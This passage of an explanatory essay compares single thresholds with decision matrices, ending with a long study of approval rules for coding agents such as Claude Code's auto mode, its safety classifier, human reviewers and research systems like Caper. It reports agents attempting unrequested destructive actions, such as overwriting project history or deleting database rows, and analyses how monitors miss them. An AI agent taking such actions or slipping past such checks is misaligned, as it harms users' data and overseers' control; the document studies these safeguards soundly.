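Some price bands were also set around the wrong price. If a security opened without an auction on its main exchange, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. On a chaotic morning those offers could be very far apart, so the midpoint might be far from what the security was worth.

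The exchanges changed the rules in 2016 and 2017. When there is no opening auction, they now normally use the previous day's closing price as the first reference price. After a pause, the other exchanges wait for the main one to reopen the security in an auction. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price within the permitted range, the main exchange extends the pause in steps of five minutes and widens the range each time. The exchanges later removed the double-width bands at the opening. Most of these changes improved the reference price and the fallback rather than adding new inputs to the table.

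It is hard to say whether they worked, because the conditions of that morning have not recurred. The nearest test came in March 2020, when the pandemic made the market-wide breaker trip four times in ten days. Those halts show only that the market fell by 7% four times, since nobody observed the same days without them. Backpack Learn's *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*, an explanatory page for traders, nevertheless concludes that the episode "proved they worked". Chen himself asked whether the market needed to be stopped so often during a genuine economic shock.

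### Just under $10,000

Cash reporting is a clear example of people gaming a single threshold. US banks must report to the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. Someone who wants to avoid the report can split $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000 on different days. This is called *structuring*, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally.

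Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, was secretly paying a man to keep quiet about past misconduct and at first withdrew $50,000 at a time. In 2012, after his bank asked about these withdrawals, he began to take out less than $10,000 each time. According to the indictment, he made at least 106 of these smaller withdrawals, totaling about $952,000, or roughly $9,000 each. He pleaded guilty to structuring the withdrawals in 2015.

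The $10,000 reporting threshold alone would have missed all 106 withdrawals. US law therefore also requires banks to report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect a crime or an attempt to avoid the $10,000 report. To apply this second rule, banks consider factors such as the pattern over several weeks, the customer's usual business and any explanation she gives. A customer who stays under $10,000 therefore can't calculate what will make her bank suspicious, and several withdrawals of $9,000 may attract more attention than one of $11,000.

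The second rule produces errors that the first could not. A Michigan grocer regularly deposited less than $10,000 because his insurance covered cash only up to that amount. In 2013 the tax authorities seized over $35,000 from his shop's account on suspicion of structuring, and later returned it. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money was legally earned in about nine in ten of the cases where its source was clear.

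Those figures cover only the cases that investigators pursued, so they do not measure how often the banks' suspicions were wrong. They do show the danger of basing a severe action on the added input. A suspicious pattern of deposits was a reasonable ground for a report or a telephone call, but weak evidence for taking a shop's money. In 2014, the tax authorities said they would generally stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone.

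## Scores observed in use in hospitals, content moderation and coding agents

The rules used by hospitals, social media companies and the makers of coding agents depend more on a model's judgement than rules based on the amount of a payment or the price of a share, which anyone can check. Some of these organisations have published figures on how their rules performed.

### A sepsis alert

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a single threshold that the hospital has chosen. This isn't an automated action as defined here, because the model doesn't treat patients.

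*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but only 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed the other 67%, and about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Doctors had already begun to treat many of the 843. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

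A different threshold would not have helped much, because the model scored a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

The alert rate also changed when the patient population changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compares the weeks before and after Covid-19 arrived. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since severe Covid can itself cause sepsis. But the Michigan hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020 because too many were spurious. A hospital could avoid such a surge by alerting staff only to a fixed number of the riskiest patients each day, but it would then miss more cases if sepsis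 had really become more common.

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that used a different definition of sepsis and depended less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the original model on Michigan patients from 2018 to 2020. The model did little better than chance when the study counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from what doctors already suspected, so a matrix that required both a high score and a doctor's suspicion would have counted the same signal twice.

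Local training makes the revised model harder for outsiders to evaluate, because a good result in one hospital is weak evidence about a version trained in another.

### Meta lowers its threshold, then raises it

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hides or removes some posts and comments without human review. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, it lowered the confidence threshold for doing this. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Meta's software normally hid a comment if it classified it as hostile with at least 80% confidence. Meta cut the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and to 25% for the Palestinian territories.

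If the scores are true probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 means wrongly hiding a comment is treated as four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up. At 0.25, it is treated as a third as bad. A rise in hostile comments could justify part of the drop from 0.8 to 0.25 even if Meta's view of the costs stayed the same. If the hostile share of comments tripled from 10% to 30%, and hostile and harmless comments each looked the same as before, the correct threshold for scores calibrated to the old share would fall from 0.8 to about 0.51. To justify 0.25, the hostile share would have to reach about 57%.

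The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined two removals that December. It found that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts but more likely to remove legitimate ones about the conflict. In one case, software removed a video of injured and dead people after a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, but software also rejected the appeal, so the appeal had much the same weakness as the first decision. The Board thought the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen, a milder action already available to Meta. By 11 December, Meta had not restored its old thresholds.

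In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that its software would need much higher confidence than before to take a post down. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The software would still search for severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but for milder ones Meta would wait for someone to report the post. Meta had also begun using a language model for a second assessment in some cases. The new rule is a decision matrix because it combines confidence, severity, users' reports and sometimes a second model.

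Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These are Meta's own measurements. Meta had also relaxed some of its content rules, and removing fewer posts reduces wrongful removals under almost any rule. The figures therefore don't show whether separating severe from mild violations did better than raising the threshold for everything would have.

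### How Claude Code acts without asking

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user for permission before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, software decides whether to allow each action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in this mode from 14 August, and it is the usual starting mode in current versions.

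Fixed rules come first:

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Matches a rule that forbids it | Claude Code blocks it |
| Reads or searches files | Normally goes ahead |
| Edits a file inside the project | Normally goes ahead, because the user can review the edit and undo it |
| Most other actions, such as running a command | Goes to a classifier |

The classifier is a second language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It checks each action against more than twenty rules, including rules about destroying data and changing shared systems, and judges whether the user authorised the action. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

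This is a decision matrix, because the response depends on the kind of action, where it happens, how easily someone can undo it and what the user asked for. It also contains vetoes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a user's rule against an action holds in every mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reconsiders only what the first has flagged, and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both on its employees' ordinary actions and on dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions:

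| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

There were 10,000 ordinary actions but only 52 dangerous ones, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The value of the second stage depends on how much harm a dangerous action could do. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. That is worthwhile if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file, but it may not be if a company's customer database is at risk. In that case, a matrix could act on the first stage alone.

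In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. When the developers also gave the classifier the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions, it did worse on the dangerous cases. When they removed the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

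### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in an artificial project. In each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The figures Anthropic published give this breakdown:

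| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A rule that let a command run only if both the classifier and the tester approved it would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise, which weakens the case for using a person as a second signal.

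Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the results. The test also measured only one kind of mistake, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the same sessions, though its earlier figure of 0.4% suggests that the classifier was not blocking everything. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

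In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not make them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison would like to see this result independently confirmed.

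### Harm in real sessions

In a second comparison, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a working company's database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

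These sessions involved real stakes, but users were not randomly assigned to an approval mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manually approved sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm regardless of the approval rule.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto sessions. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so the comparison cannot show which mode leads to less harm overall.

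### Two commands with the same text

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode from outside the company. The paper begins with a standard command for clearing out old build files. Depending on a project's settings, the command can delete only those files or delete the source code. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart, much as the bank's score could not separate travellers from thieves when they all scored 0.95.

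Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records its effects. A language model then reads a short report of those effects and decides whether to keep or discard the result. The researchers tested it on 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, in which an agent can do harm while carrying out a reasonable-looking request. They also built 102 tasks in which a routine tool secretly damages files, and paired each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

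| | Harm on SABER | Harm on the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because only the approval step differed. Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so these rows don't test the product as Anthropic sells it. The harm rates come from tasks designed to cause trouble, so ordinary use should be much safer.

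A further experiment tested how much the report of effects helped Caper's approving model. Without the report, the model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it predicted the effects from the code, it let harm through in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it saw the actual effects, those rates were 7.8% and 1.0%. This is good evidence for using a signal from outside the model's own judgement. With the report, a weaker model also blocked far fewer twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but it let harm through in more of the dangerous tasks (33.3% instead of 25.5%).

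Trying an action in a copy of a folder first works only if the action's effects stay inside the copy. Deleting the copy does not take back a sent email or reverse a bank transfer.

Anthropic has also added such inputs to its classifier. The classifier now receives information about any unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. It also checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code there.

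### Proposals that raise the bar with the stakes

Other designers want the rule to take account of severity explicitly. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action a belongs to it if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a)).

The conditions are that the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and has the authority to act. R(a) is the severity of the action, and the required confidence α never falls as severity rises. For example, an agent rebooking a business trip may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, but must ask before booking anything abroad.

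The cost formula for a single threshold gives the same result. If needlessly stopping an agent costs €10 of a developer's time, the agent should act when it is at least 90% likely to be right if a wrong action costs €90, and at least 99.9% likely if a wrong action costs €9,990. By contrast, the bank's threshold for freezing an account fell as payments grew, because a larger payment raised the cost of doing nothing.

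A confidence of 99.9% is hard to check. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. Few organisations have that many records of agents making irreversible changes, which is one argument for giving those decisions to people.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that a series of permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. An organisation may allow a person to draft a payment or approve one, but not to do both for the same payment. A threshold or matrix applied to each step separately would miss this.

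Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a design that uses confidence to choose one of six responses: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, ask a person, or stop. They would calculate confidence from several inputs, including request clarity and data quality, but leave the exact formula to a later document.

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends sorting actions into three groups. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. If the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system takes a safe default action.

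None of these three proposals reports a test against a single threshold. The first two are conceptual, and the third is guidance for customers. The system in *READY or Not* (2026) uses, by design, a single threshold for all four kinds of decision it can make. It picks the cheapest threshold that beats the target reliability by five percentage points on trial data, in case those data were unusually easy.

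### Two tests of the idea

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared flat and tiered cut-offs directly. A model reads a description of an office task and gives its confidence that the agent needs each of 15 permissions, such as access to a database. Under the tiered rule, a high-risk permission needs more confidence than a low-risk one. Noyan tested a small model trained for the purpose and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model, on 100 new tasks. "Excess risk" is the average weight of permissions that the agent received but did not need, with the riskiest counting three points each:

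| Cut-offs | Small model: excess risk | Small model: tasks with every permission needed | Haiku: excess risk | Haiku: tasks with every permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 78% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |
| 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 by risk | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |

With the small model, the tiered rule was slightly better than a flat 0.5 in both respects, but a flat 0.8 had the lowest excess risk. If results for flat cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.8 fell on a straight line, the tiers would complete about four more tasks in 100 than a flat cut-off with the same excess risk with the small model, and about two more with Haiku. Those gains are small for a test of 100 tasks. Noyan also tried four sets of tiers but only two flat cut-offs, so the tiers had more chances to do well. None of the settings met the standard Noyan had set in advance for using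 the system to block tasks.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, found a much larger difference, but in a simulation. Their imaginary agents carried out tasks of 20 actions each, 14% of which were irreversible. A controller could let an action run, have software check it, try it in an isolated copy or send it to a person. Every rule below had the same computing budget. The figures are the share of tasks with at least one serious error:

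| The rule ranks actions by | Software checks only | All the options |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 19.25% | 14.75% |
| Harm if it fails | 15.47% | 4.38% |
| The researchers' combined rule | 15.53% | 7.02% |

The table separates the two effects that the bank's matrix combined. Adding milder actions and human review to a rule based on the chance of failure cut serious errors by 4.5 percentage points. Also accounting for harm cut them by almost 8 more percentage points.

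The combined rule was no better at preventing serious errors than a much simpler rule that multiplied the chance of failure by the harm and compared the result with one cut-off. Like the bank's single cut-off on pL/(1 − p), the simpler rule combines probability and harm as a decision matrix does, but without a table. It had serious errors in 5.82% of tasks, but it sent 12.6% of actions to people, compared with 8.7% for the combined rule.

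Zhang and colleagues also gave each task a total risk budget and required the controller to intervene more often once it was used up. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with serious errors rose to 11.82%. After the budget ran out, the controller concentrated its interventions on whatever came late in the task, even when the risk was low.

### Should risky actions go to people?

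The simulation assumes that human reviewers leave 4% of errors uncorrected, but in Anthropic's test, people let 86.4% of dangerous commands through.

Reviewers in another experiment did better but were still unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who decided case by case approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission requests. Those who had first written four rules approved 66.8%. The second group saw only the actions their rules had sent to them, so writing the rules did not necessarily make them more lenient.

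These rates can replace the 4% in the simulation. Take an irreversible action with a 10% chance of being wrong and a harm of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running it directly has an expected cost of 0.08. At the prices in the main simulation, a software check adds about 0.012 and a person about 0.031:

| Option | Errors that remain | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run it directly | 100% | 0.080 |
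| Software check | 42% | 0.045 |
| Person, as the simulation assumes | 4% | 0.034 |
| Person who approves 40.3% of bad actions | 40.3% | 0.063 |
| Person who approves 86.4% of bad actions | 86.4% | 0.100 |

Under the simulation's assumption, sending the action to a person is the best choice. Under the middle figure, it is worse than a software check, and under Anthropic's figure, it is worse than doing nothing. The studies used different tasks, so the exact losses mean little, but a rule that sends risky actions to people clearly depends on how well they review them.

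Fewer approval requests would probably not be enough by themselves, since the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Defenders of tiered approval can still argue that the testers saw too many requests, and that people might pay more attention if a system asked only about irreversible actions. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design, though, rather than because it is dangerous.

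Too many approval requests also lead people to turn off the safeguard, and a strict rule they turn off protects them less than a lenient one they keep. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything.

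Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The paid testers did not check that carefully, but an engineer responsible for a database who gets one request a week to delete part of it may read that request far more closely than a tester reads the fiftieth request of an afternoon. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and a history of the agent's actions. Wu and colleagues gave their report of observed effects only to a language model, but it could also help an engineer reviewing such a request.
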